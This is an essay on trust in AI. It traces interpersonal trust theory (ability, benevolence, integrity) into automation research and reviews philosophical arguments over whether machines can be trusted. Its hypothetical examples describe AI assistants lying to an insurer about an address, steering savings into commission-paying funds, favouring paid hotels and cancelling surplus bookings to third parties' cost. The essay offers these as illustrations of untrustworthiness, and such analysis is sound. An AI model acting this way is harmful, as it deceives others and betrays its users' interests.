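# Judging machines by ability and harm avoidance: how far interpersonal trust theory applies

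## The two qualities and where they come from

In the 1950s social psychologists took up the question of why people willingly depend on others who could let them down, and sociologists and management scholars followed. Their theories use different terms, but in many of them people weigh two qualities before they depend on someone. The first is *ability*, also called competence or performance, which means being able to achieve the result the trusting person wants. The second is *harm avoidance*, which means not causing harm to the trusting person or to anybody else, whatever the inner cause of that behavior. Since the 1980s researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, have applied these theories to autopilots and factory controllers, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI). This raises two separate questions: whether people judge machines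 by these two qualities, and whether their judgments are right.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

A *trustor* is the one who trusts, and a *trustee* is the person or machine being trusted. The most widely used definition of trust comes from the management paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trustor, regardless of whether the trustor can monitor or control that party. Predictability and cooperation can both exist without this willingness. An employee whose boss punishes everyone who brings bad news can predict the boss perfectly but still won't take the risk of bringing any. Two colleagues may work together smoothly only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, which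 leaves neither with much to lose.

*Reliance* requires less than trust. People rely on something when they act on the expectation that it will work, without any view of its motives, as they do when they sit on a chair. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, an influential review of the engineering research, distinguish the two slightly differently. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and note that other factors affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it switched off because there is too little time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

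People can believe a system is unsafe and inaccurate when it is safe and accurate, and vice versa. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates *actual trustworthiness*, the qualities that make a trustee worth trusting, from *perceived trustworthiness*, the qualities people believe it has. Engineers who build a safe and reliable system still cannot program people's impression of it, which often forms quickly and from limited cues.

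*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See plot an operator's trust against the automation's capability, and the two match along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal are overtrust, which leads people to misuse automation, and points below it are distrust, which leads them to reject automation that would have helped. One of their examples of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is a group of paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Trust has good *resolution* if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and good *specificity* if it follows the particular function in use, or the particular moment, and not just the system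 as a whole.

This graph compares trust with capability, which Lee and See equate there with trustworthiness. An operator whose trust falls on the diagonal has correctly judged how well the machine does its job, but may have no idea what else it does. If trustworthiness has two parts, so does calibration, and a person can get one right and the other wrong.

### The 1995 model, step by step

The model of Mayer and colleagues is a chain of causes that begins with the trustor and ends in a loop. The trustor's *propensity to trust* is a stable disposition that varies with upbringing, personality and culture. It is all people have to go on before they know anything about a particular trustee. Some people trust where most observers would see no grounds for it, and others refuse to trust even when the grounds are good.

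As trustors learn about a trustee, they form a view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. *Ability* is the set of skills and competencies that let the trustee have influence within a specific domain. Trust therefore depends on the task. A company may trust an analyst with technical work but not with the first phone call to an important customer. *Benevolence*, or *goodwill*, is the extent to which the trustee seems to want to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit in it. It is an attachment to this particular trustor rather than kindness in general. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being obliged to. *Integrity* is keeping to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs may still lack integrity in the eyes of a trustor who rejects that principle.

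These perceptions, together with propensity, produce trust. Trust is still only a willingness, and nobody has risked anything by holding it. The trustor next compares it with the *perceived risk* of the situation, meaning the chances of gain and loss that have nothing to do with this particular trustee. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the trustor acts: the supervisor hands over the important account. Mayer and colleagues name this step *risk-taking in relationship*. In symbols, which they do not themselves use, the chain is

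T = f(A, B, I, P), and the trustor takes the risk if T > R,

where A, B and I are perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, P is propensity, T is trust and R is perceived risk. Finally the outcome feeds back. A good result raises the trustor's view of the trustee and a bad one lowers it, but which of the three perceptions moves depends on how the trustor explains the result. A manager whose subordinate bungles a task may blame incompetence, indifference or dishonesty.

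The function f is the least finished part of the theory. Mayer and colleagues hold that a perceived lack of any one factor can undermine trust, which suggests that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. But they also allow that a fair amount of trust may develop when one factor is low. In their example, a very able manager deals dishonestly with others but has consistently favoured one employee. That employee has reason to expect more favour, but also to wonder when the manager will be dishonest with him or her too. Mayer and colleagues leave open what the employee will do. They do predict that integrity should matter most early in a relationship, because a trustor can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence should matter more later, because the trustor has to deal with the trustee to see it.

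The paper is theoretical, offering six propositions for others to test but no data of its own. Its model concerns one trustor and one trustee inside an organisation, and the paper warns that it may not hold elsewhere. Applying the model to machines is a later extension that the paper did not propose.

### How three factors become two

The pairing of ability with harm avoidance is older than the threefold scheme. Mayer and colleagues list 23 earlier works and the causes of trust that each names. Eight of the 23 pair some form of ability with some form of motive, concern or principle, and nothing else. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, in 1960, held that to trust someone to bring about a benefit one must believe that the person has the "ability and intention" to do so. Hovland, Janis and Kelley, in the Yale studies of persuasion published in 1953, found the credibility of a speaker to rest on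 expertise and on whether the speaker had a motive to lie. The sociologist Bernard Barber, in 1983, described one expectation of technically competent performance and another of fiduciary responsibility, which is the duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. (Barber's full scheme has a third and more general expectation, persistence, which fits individual trustees less well.)

The case for combining benevolence and integrity is that both affect what a trustee will do with power over the trustor, while ability affects what the trustee could do. A knowledgeable mentor is able to help, but is likely to do so only out of goodwill or principle. However, a trustee can have one of these motives without the other. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee confesses a mistake to a manager who has excellent ability and spotless integrity but no particular attachment to the employee.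 The manager may well use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A scheme that combines benevolence and integrity would give this manager a single score for both, when the employee needs to know each separately.

Deutsch's use of "intention" leaves another gap, because a trustee who intends to produce the benefit can still do damage in the process. The sociologist Diego Gambetta came closer to harm avoidance when he described trust as the expectation of an act that is "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us", but this covers only harm to "us".

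Psychologists who study how people perceive each other separately arrived at a similar pair. The stereotype content model, a theory of how people see social groups, holds that people judge others on two dimensions. *Warmth* is how good or bad the others' intentions seem, and *competence* is how able they seem to carry those intentions out. Competence makes good intentions more useful and bad ones more dangerous. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) match competence to the ability of the 1995 model and warmth to its benevolence, and propose the two as the core of trustworthiness in both people and AI. This matching gives integrity no separate place, but integrity reappears when they sort the requirements that governments place on AI. They put fairness and privacy protection under warmth, although a system can satisfy both by following rules, without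 any warmth. They put safety under competence.

### From people to machines

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer, suggested in 1975 that trust might govern how people use automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir developed the idea in 1987, combining Barber's expectations with a 1985 theory by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna that trust in close relationships passes through three stages. Partners first learn to predict each other's behaviour, then come to see each other as dependable, and finally have faith that goes beyond the evidence. Muir expected operators to pass through the same stages with a machine.

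Her later work with Neville Moray did not fit that order. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had faith in it from the start, and dependability and predictability came later. Lee and See reconcile the results by treating the three as kinds of information rather than stages. Machines usually come with a statement of purpose and new acquaintances seldom do, so trust in a machine can begin with that statement.

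Barber's second expectation carried over less well to machines. Muir and Moray's list of attributes still includes responsibility, along with reliability, dependability, competence, predictability and faith. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) says operators see a machine as responsible because they are familiar with it and depend on it. Barber meant a duty owed by the trustee, but Sheridan's explanation is based on the user's history and includes no such duty.

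The lasting form of the translation comes from a 2004 review by Lee and See. They sorted the factors from about fourteen earlier works, most of them about people, under three terms from a 1992 study by Lee and Moray: *performance*, *process* and *purpose*. Each term covered one of the three factors of the 1995 model.

| In people | In machines | What the operator learns | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
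| Ability: skills within a domain | Performance: how well the automation has worked, and how reliably | What it does | Little |
| Integrity: keeping to principles the trustor accepts | Process: algorithms that suit the situation and that the operator can understand | How it works | Whether the principles are morally acceptable |
| Benevolence: wanting to do good to the trustor | Purpose: use within the limits of what the designer intended | Why someone built it | Any attitude of the trustee toward the trustor |

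Reliability is one of four bases of trust that Aneil Mishra drew from interviews with managers. Mayer and colleagues treated it as a moral quality whose absence damages integrity, since an unreliable colleague breaks his word. Lee and See treated it as a technical quality and classified it under performance, because an unreliable machine merely works badly.

The change to benevolence is the largest. Lee and See say that automation lacks intentionality and instead has a purpose that embodies its designers' intentions. They nonetheless treat purpose as the counterpart of goodwill, as a perception that the trustee is well disposed toward the trustor. But a machine can fulfil its designer's purpose without anyone wishing its user well. A player who uses a slot machine exactly as its designer intended will lose money, because the designer intended that too.

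A designer's good intentions do not ensure that a machine will avoid harm. When an autopilot does something its designers did not want, engineers can treat the behaviour as a malfunction and look for the faulty part. But modern AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data, and Li and colleagues point out that this learning, along with the opacity of the algorithms, makes the behaviour hard to predict. The developers' intentions are therefore weaker evidence of what the system will do. The term "purpose" covers why the developers built the system, but not what it is disposed to do.

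The definition of trust also had to be broadened to include machines. Mayer and colleagues confined it to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a piece of automation, will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition let researchers study trust in machines, but it left unresolved the philosophical dispute over whether a machine can have goodwill. Operators may attribute intentions to machines regardless. Lee and See expected this to happen as automation became more sophisticated and took on human features such as speech.

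In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) examined how each part of the 1995 model applies to automation and concluded that the three factors of trustworthiness carry over least cleanly. Ability still applies, but people may not see integrity or benevolence in some machines, which poses a difficulty for the many rating scales based on this model.

Everett and colleagues again reduce the list to two. *Performance trust* rests on perceived ability, and *moral trust* on whether the system seems ethical and sincere. They group process and purpose with integrity and benevolence on the moral side, which concerns whether the system is "good". This restores some of the moral content the engineers had removed, but it reinterprets process and purpose, since an operator can understand an algorithm and find it suited to the task without learning anything about its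 ethics.

### Four meanings of "not causing harm"

Ability has kept roughly the same meaning through all these schemes, but the other quality has changed in meaning and combines at least four things that don't always occur together.

Goodwill toward the trustor is a motive that favours one person over others. In the 1995 paper's example, an able but dishonest manager is benevolent toward a favourite employee, supplying that employee with resources at the expense of colleagues.

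Adherence to principles is impartial by comparison, but its worth depends on the principles and on who finds them acceptable. A strictly principled trustee may harm the trustor when the principles require it, as with the confessed mistake. A dishonest trustor may be satisfied with a trustee whose principles permit dishonesty.

People can cause harm without meaning to. Mayer and colleagues describe a mentor who wants to help a protégé but, not knowing who in the company should hear about what, seriously damages the protégé's career. The harm comes from the mentor's lack of ability. This explains how Li and colleagues can put the safety of an AI system under competence, while other authors would count a safe system as one that avoids harm. The difference affects how to interpret studies, because people who say they trust a machine for its competence may partly mean that it has not hurt anyone.

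Harm to third parties is the sense of harm most easily left out of theories of trust, because most of them describe only two parties. Sheridan, for example, adapts six foundations of morality from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of which is caring for others and never harming them. When he applies this foundation to automation, it becomes a requirement that the machine care about its user and cause no harm "to him or her", which leaves out everyone else. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people have a matching bias, placing more trust in self-driving cars that protect them as passengers than in cars that protect pedestrians. A passenger's trust in such a car is a sound guide to the passenger's own safety but a poor guide to the safety of pedestrians. People do sometimes consider third parties, though. Many distrust autonomous weapons, however efficient, largely because they see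 them as less moral than human soldiers.

Goodwill and principle can cause harmless behaviour, while accidents and damage to outsiders are kinds of harm. If we define harm avoidance by what happens, whatever the cause, we can apply it to a machine whether or not the machine has motives. But this definition is less useful for prediction. If we know that a friend cares about us, we can partly predict how the friend will act in situations that have never come up, and we can predict less from a clean record alone.

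Harm avoidance as defined also overlaps with ability, because failing at a task can do damage. The workable rule is to judge ability by whether the trustee achieves the result the trustor asked for, and harm avoidance by everything else the trustee's conduct causes, including the consequences of failure.

### An assistant with access to the bank account

Suppose a household gives a software assistant access to its bank account and asks it to pay the bills on time, find cheaper contracts and move spare money into savings.

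An assistant with high ability and high harm avoidance pays each bill on the right day, keeps enough in the account for emergencies, and asks before it makes an unusual payment. It gets a better insurance price by comparing honest quotes. The household can reasonably give it wide access for these tasks. This doesn't show whether it should manage a pension, because ability is specific to a domain.

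An assistant with high ability and low harm avoidance pays the bills just as punctually, and the bills may be lower. But it gets the insurance price by giving the insurer a false address, or it moves the household's savings into a fund that pays a commission to the assistant's supplier. The false address helps the household and wrongs the insurer until a claim fails, and then it harms the household too. The commission benefits the supplier from the start, and an assistant that earns it may be working just as its designers intended. The household sees the assistant's ability every month in the paid bills, but it would have to look elsewhere to find either harm.

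When an assistant has low ability and high harm avoidance, whether it is harmless depends partly on how much its users rely on it. This assistant cannot read half of the bills. It leaves those unpaid, tells the household at once, and doesn't move money when it is unsure. It is nearly useless, but it does no damage as long as somebody reads the messages and pays the bills by hand. If the household stops checking, the unpaid bills lead to late fees and a disconnected telephone.

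If the assistant is low in both qualities, it pays the electricity bill twice, misses the rent and sends the account number to a stranger who asks for it by email. The household will probably notice the missing rent within weeks and withdraw access, so the visible incompetence limits how long the damage can go on. It does not limit the size of a single loss, because even an unskilled assistant with access can empty the account in one transfer.

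In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the household can respond to its doubts without settling them. A cap on transfers lowers the perceived risk, so the household needs less trust to go ahead. The cap also has a side effect that Mayer and colleagues describe in organisations, where strong controls can keep trust from developing because people attribute good conduct to the controls. If a year passes without a large unauthorised transfer, the household learns that the cap works, but not what the assistant would do without it.

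## Whether a machine can have goodwill: the philosophical arguments

A household can judge its bill-paying software by how well it works and how much damage it does, without asking whether it cares about anyone. Many philosophers think this leaves out what matters most, because people trust someone only if they expect that person to show goodwill or keep a commitment. They think a machine can do neither. If they are right, people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, and much of the theory of trust between people does not apply to machines.

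### The objection in steps

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives a detailed version of the objection. He wrote against the ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group, which ask for trustworthiness in the people and organisations behind an AI system and also in the technology itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust differs from reliance. To trust someone is to expect that person to act out of goodwill or to keep a commitment.
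2. Machines have no goodwill and cannot make commitments.
3. Therefore people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.
4. Nothing can be trustworthy unless people can trust it.
5. Therefore "trustworthy AI" is a category error, meaning that it applies a word to the wrong kind of thing.

The first premise joins two accounts of trust. The philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones hold that people who trust someone expect goodwill from that person. On this account, a friend who deserves trust keeps a secret because he cares about the person who told him and because he knows she is counting on him. If he keeps quiet only to stay out of trouble, she can rely on him but has no grounds to trust him.

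Katherine Hawley's account of trust is based on commitment, whereas Baier's and Jones's are based on goodwill. As Stamatiou and Karakonstantis explain in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Hawley thinks that when we trust people to do something, we expect them to have a commitment to do it. The commitment may be an explicit promise, or it may come with a role. Motives matter little in her account, because to be trustworthy "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment". A babysitter who keeps every promise purely for the money is trustworthy by Hawley's standard but not by Baier's.

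Ryan also discusses a "rational" account, in which trust is only a prediction that the trustee will perform. He accepts that AI can satisfy this account. Passengers can have confidence in a self-driving car, believe in its competence, and be physically vulnerable to its actions. But he classifies such predictions as reliance rather than trust, because they leave out the trustee's motives. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger reached the same conclusion, calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in Everett and colleagues' review).

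Even if machines cannot have goodwill, they can still have both ability and harm avoidance, because harm avoidance requires only that a machine be safe. A lift, for example, can be safe without meaning well. However, we usually expect another person to be harmless because we think they mean well, and without goodwill we would not have that reason to expect the same of a machine.

### Whether trust needs a motive

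Ryan supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can count on decent treatment, but if he stopped, he would not be betraying their trust, because they have none in him. The good treatment may also end wherever the sanctions do. A household that has capped its assistant's transfers is in a similar position.

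Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance by the readiness to feel betrayed. People are disappointed when a computer won't start or a lift is out of order, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. He tests this on a story by Herman Tavani about a future car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and the robot refuses his order to drive through a red light because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software left it no freedom to do anything else.

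Ordinary speech uses the word "trust" less strictly. As Viehoff (2023) notes in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, people say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or that they don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly. Georg Starke and co-authors argued in 2021 that if the meaning of a word is its use, then trust covers far more than relationships between persons. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a reply defending the narrower view, objects that on this principle any mistake would stop being a mistake once enough people made it. That is a fair answer to the claim that usage proves machines are proper objects of trust, but it does not show that the broader usage is a mistake, since a word can have both a strict and a loose sense.

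Landes, Claessens and Everett asked people how such sentences sound. According to Everett and colleagues, who cite the work as a preprint, participants found "I trust the AI" natural and sensible, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five. This counts against the idea that "trust" in everyday speech just means reliance on something regular, because few things are as regular as the moon. Everett and colleagues take the result to suggest that people think AI can have good intentions. A simpler explanation is that people talk about trusting things that have a job to do, which AI systems have and the moon doesn't. People also talk about trusting a phone battery, which hardly anyone credits with intentions. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing AI with ordinary tools.

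Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, offer a different reason for keeping the word "trust". They accept that it may be a category error to trust an AI system on the assumption that it has inner motives. But they argue that reliance, as philosophers describe it, depends on regular and predictable behaviour, which AI systems are often too complex and opaque to provide. Since uncertainty is essential to trust, they conclude that the concept can still apply. This seems too quick, because uncertainty may be necessary for trust but is not sufficient. A farmer can be uncertain about the rain without trusting it. The argument does show that "just rely on it" is poor advice about a system whose behaviour is hard to predict.

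Viehoff raises the less familiar difficulty that a definition restricted to agents also limits our ability to distrust things that are not agents. Suppose a bank's scoring program predicts defaults accurately but treats some applicants unfairly. If we can fault a machine only for being unreliable, the applicants cannot express what is wrong with this one. Ryan would say that they should complain about the bank, but they may also want to criticize the program, for instance by saying that no other bank should buy it.

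The first premise is therefore plausible for the kind of trust that can be betrayed, but it does not hold for every useful sense of the word. Lee and See's broader definition, written for engineering, requires no motive.

### Whether machines lack goodwill and commitments

Ryan gives two reasons for denying that AI has goodwill. The first is that AI feels nothing. If a system cannot be satisfied or suffer, nothing matters to it, so it cannot care that someone is counting on it. The second is that AI's responses follow criteria its designers set, so even a convincing display of emotion is only a programmed reaction.

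Ryan's second reason holds up less well today than his first. Manzini and colleagues point out that AI systems learn from experience instead of following hand-written instructions, and that they can act in ways their developers did not intend. Learned responses are not scripted, but this does not show that the systems feel anything, so Ryan's first reason is unaffected. He also limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he considered general AI still speculative. Assistants that handle a wide range of tasks do not fit easily into that category, so his conclusion does not necessarily apply to them.

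*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches Ryan's conclusion without requiring the trustee to have feelings. It argues that the function of trust is to help people overcome their vulnerability, and that trust can do this only if the trustee is responsive to being trusted. On this view, animals and institutions could be responsive but narrow AI cannot, so people should trust those who can respond to trust and be held responsible. But it is unclear what counts as a response. An assistant might double-check a booking when the user mentions that a job interview depends on it. It would then be reacting to the user's dependence, even if the dependence doesn't matter to it. Whether that is enough depends on how much of human responsiveness the argument requires.

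Hawley's account requires the machine to have commitments. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue that it can have none, because an AI system cannot be obliged to act in anyone's interest and merely carries out tasks that people have set for it. They add that it seems absurd to call a person vulnerable to an AI, whereas Ryan thinks people are obviously vulnerable to AI. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis are probably referring to vulnerability to betrayal, and Ryan to vulnerability to any loss that the machine can cause.

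Their opening example shows why the second meaning matters. An American couple sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had sent them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them. A navigation app that finds the fastest route has done what its user asked. If that route leads through a dangerous area and robbers attack the user there, the harm falls outside the task and involves no betrayal.

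So the second premise is strong as a claim about feelings and moral responsibility, at least for the systems Ryan had in mind. Those who reply to the objection mostly accept the premise and look for something that could substitute for goodwill.

### A contract in place of a motive

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) build on Hawley's account and turn the commitment into a contract. By this they mean any expectation about how a system will behave, whether or not it has legal force, and they insist that it must be explicit before anyone can discuss trust in the system. An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they believe it has this capability, see some risk in using it, and accept vulnerability to what it does.

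One of their examples is a model whose yes-or-no predictions are no more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose an explanation reveals that the model is right more often about some groups of loan applicants than others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer can now tell when to rely on its predictions. Trusting a model to be correct therefore means being able to distinguish the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

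They call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A user who trusts a model because of its attractive screen design would go on trusting it if someone secretly made its predictions worse, so this trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. Warranted trust is in this respect stricter than calibrated trust, which could be accurate by luck. The definition also suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

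Two kinds of evidence can produce warranted trust. People trust a doctor who cites respected studies, because her reasoning matches their idea of good medical reasoning. They also trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For AI models, the first kind of evidence comes from explanations of how the model reaches its decisions, and the second from evaluations of its behaviour. An evaluation is useful only to the extent that it matches real use, so Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on evaluations as trust in the evaluation scheme.

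The contract can cover harm as well as performance. If the contract is that the model will not discriminate by race, an evaluator can check whether it performs equally well for large, representative samples of people of different races. Harm avoidance then becomes a list of clauses that evaluators can test one at a time. Writing these clauses is difficult even for familiar harms, because there are several mathematical measures of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them. The list also leaves out any harm that nobody thought to write down.

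Another problem is that Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness by what a system can do, which turns harm avoidance into another form of ability. A model that is capable of keeping a contract may still break it. This makes little difference for a simple classifier, which will do the same thing under the same conditions. For a system whose conduct varies with its circumstances, an evaluator would also need to know when the system will use that capability.

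Jacovi and colleagues say that the term "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. This answers Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, because the obligation no longer has to fall on the machine.

### The assistant and its developer

Manzini and colleagues treat both the assistant and its developer as trustees. They replace goodwill and integrity with *alignment*, meaning here that the trustee's conduct fits the user's values and interests. They assess the assistant and the developer separately for competence and alignment, which gives four conditions.

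Manzini and colleagues illustrate misplaced trust with travel booking. A user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's preferences, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for special access to the user. The table extends this case to all four conditions, but only the paid placement comes from Manzini and colleagues.

| Condition | What it requires | A holiday booking that fails it |
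|---|---|---|
| a.1 Assistant's competence | The assistant can do what it is supposed to do | It confuses two airports with similar names |
| a.2 Assistant's alignment | The assistant fits the user's values and interests | It picks the hotel that paid over the one the user would prefer |
| b.1 Developer's competence | The developer can build a capable assistant | The developer doesn't know how to test bookings that cross time zones |
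| b.2 Developer's alignment | The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant | The developer sells hotels a higher place in the results |

The paid placement violates both alignment conditions, but the assistant is still competent because the flights and hotel booking are valid. The user may never see the better offer, and checking the booking would not reveal the problem, since developers know what the assistant optimises for and users generally don't.

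For the assistant, alignment concerns how its behaviour fits the user's interests, and Manzini and colleagues attribute no motives to it. They do ask about the developer's motives, which is reasonable because a company consists of people who have them. Ryan should accept this part, since he allows people to trust developers and objects only to trusting the technology.

But the fourth condition combines the developer's competence with its motives, which a user may need to keep apart. A developer can want to build an aligned assistant and not know how. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant that its developer has trained further on posts from a Reddit forum, where people without medical training discuss their illnesses. The assistant gives convincing but unsafe advice, though nobody intended it to. Incompetence and greed call for different remedies, but the user of a misaligned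 assistant will often be unable to tell which is the cause.

The fourth condition is also easier to satisfy than Baier's standard. A company that builds an honest travel assistant only because regulators would fine it for a dishonest one still has a motive to build an aligned assistant. Like Potter's employer, the company behaves well because of outside pressure, so users can count on good bookings only while the regulator enforces the rules.

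An assistant that is aligned with its user can also harm other people. A travel assistant could reserve rooms in five hotels and cancel four of them the evening before, which suits its user and costs the hotels money. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values an assistant should follow, and note that a user's values may be harmful to others. An assistant could meet all four of their conditions while making life worse for everyone except its user.

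To show that the conditions hold, they ask for evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's internal practices, and oversight by outside bodies. The travel company might test whether hotel payments change the bookings, publish its rules for ranking hotels, and let an auditor compare the bookings with what users would have chosen. Outside oversight is necessary because a company that profits from paid placement has a reason to test its effects badly.

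Evidence of this kind also reduces the need for trust, as Manzini and colleagues acknowledge. Some philosophers call the resulting attitude *confidence*, meaning reliance based on external rules and guarantees rather than beliefs about anyone's motives. A patient can have confidence in a hospital without knowing any of its doctors. If "trustworthy" describes the system and "trust" describes its users' attitude, a system could then be trustworthy without anyone needing to trust it, just as a cashier can be honest even if the bank counts the money every evening.

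### Trusting the institution

Another reply changes the trustee from a machine to an institution that uses one. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, think that existing accounts either restrict trustworthiness to full moral agents, which makes the idea of trustworthy AI nonsensical, or reduce it to reliability. They try to avoid both problems by treating an AI system as a complex system embedded in an institution. In their view, such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both.

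They apply this only to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. On their account, a bank's system for deciding on loans, for example, would have to predict repayment well and also respond to whatever makes a refusal unfair. That response might come from the program or from a loan officer who overrules it.

Roger Mayer, who co-authored the 1995 model of trust, makes a similar argument with Singh in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. They say it is hard to ascribe integrity, and especially benevolence, to AI as a purely technical object, so they apply ability, benevolence and integrity to the AI together with the organisation that uses it. Because a trustor may have no personal relationship with an organisation such as a bank, they reinterpret benevolence as concern for the trustor and for others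 like the trustor.

This keeps goodwill and integrity distinct, whereas alignment does not. In one of their examples, a bank's AI favours married mortgage applicants. A married couple who think banks should not discriminate against single people may see the system as benevolent toward them but lacking in integrity. Their own application will do well, but they have learned that the bank is willing to treat people unfairly and may treat them unfairly another time.

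Ryan rejects a related proposal, that people can trust networks of humans and machines. He says that eBay's users trust the company to protect them from fraud but rely on its algorithms to show them relevant products, and that calling the whole network trustworthy hides this difference. He notes that philosophers also disagree about companies. Some think that an organisation can itself be trusted, while others think that trusting it is a complicated way of trusting the people in it.

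The institutional account works best when the institution controls what the AI does, as a bank does if its staff review the difficult applications. It explains less about an assistant that takes hundreds of actions for a user between human checks. Judging the institution reveals less about the machine's conduct when the machine decides more of that conduct itself.

### Whether the word makes a difference

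Ryan's worry about the phrase "trustworthy AI" is partly practical. He fears that it encourages people to see machines as human and lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to both concerns.

Dorsch and Deroy recruited 617 people online in June 2024 and analysed the answers of 478, excluding those who failed a language or attention check or fell outside the age limits. Participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then judged three short scenarios involving AI in cars and rated eight statements about the technology. Dorsch and Deroy had predicted that the word "trustworthy" would lead people to hold the AI less accountable, blame it less, and accept the technology less overall.

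None of these predictions held. The average blame rating was 3.50 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group, and the accountability ratings were 3.47 and 3.53. The differences in blame, accountability and overall acceptance were not statistically significant. The "trustworthy" group did agree significantly more with two of the eight statements, that automotive AI cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003) and that learning to use it would be easy (p = 0.048). With eight statements tested, the second result could easily be chance, but the first would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

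The "trustworthy" group was more inclined to say that the AI cared, but the label did not significantly change how competent people thought the technology was, whether they believed it served their interests, or whether they intended to use it.

Even the effect on perceived care is hard to interpret. The guidelines for trustworthy AI said it should care about ethical norms or understand moral principles, and the preprint version of the study (2024) includes a check on this definition that participants had to pass for their answers to count. They had just confirmed that trustworthy AI cares about ethical norms, so perhaps they had to say that it cares. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that their wording may have produced the result.

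The experiment weakly supports Ryan's fear that the word makes machines seem human. It does not support the fear about responsibility, but it measured only how much people blamed the AI, not its makers. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that companies and lawmakers could say "reliable" instead without losing anything. But "reliable" covers only ability, not harm avoidance, since a product can reliably do harm.

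### What could replace motive as a basis for prediction

Goodwill gives us grounds to predict how someone will act in new situations where a clean record alone does not. Suppose a friend is looking after a house when the ceiling starts leaking. The owners left no instructions about leaks, but they can expect her to turn off the water because she wants things to go well for them. No contract could list every case that her goodwill covers. Goodwill also motivates people when nobody is watching, unlike the fear that makes Potter's employer behave.

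If a machine has no goodwill, harm avoidance loses this support, but a stable disposition to avoid harm could partly replace it. If a system tends to choose the less harmful option across many kinds of situations, including those in which nobody checks, users have some reason to expect the same in the next one. A system could have this disposition without feeling anything, so Ryan's point about feelings does not rule it out. This leaves open what evidence would show that a system has the disposition.

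Researchers can test whether good conduct carries over to situations unlike those in training. But Jacovi and colleagues explain that a test result supports a prediction only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle later, and a new situation may resemble none of them. Understanding how the system reaches its decisions would help researchers predict what it will do in such a situation. For example, if a travel assistant compares every offer with the user's preferences, and for that reason rejects a hotel that paid for priority, it will probably also reject an airline that paid for priority. The explanation supports this prediction only if it describes the process that actually produced the first choice.

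The developer's incentives are weaker evidence, but users can often learn about them more easily. If a company earns commission on hotels, users can guess which way its assistant will lean when their instructions leave it a choice.

We can read people's motives from cues such as a kind manner partly because we know how people in general work. Users may be tempted to rely on the same cues with AI systems. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, warn against carrying these expectations over to AI systems, whose motivational make-up they describe as alien and unpredictable.

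Systems that plan complicate Ryan's second premise. Manzini and colleagues describe assistants that take a high-level goal, such as organising a birthday party, and carry out a long series of actions without instructions for each one. They doubt that such assistants have intentions, and use "agency" to mean only the capacity to act in this way. Still, if the first venue is full, the assistant will look for another, and the simplest way to predict this is to treat it as trying to organise a party.

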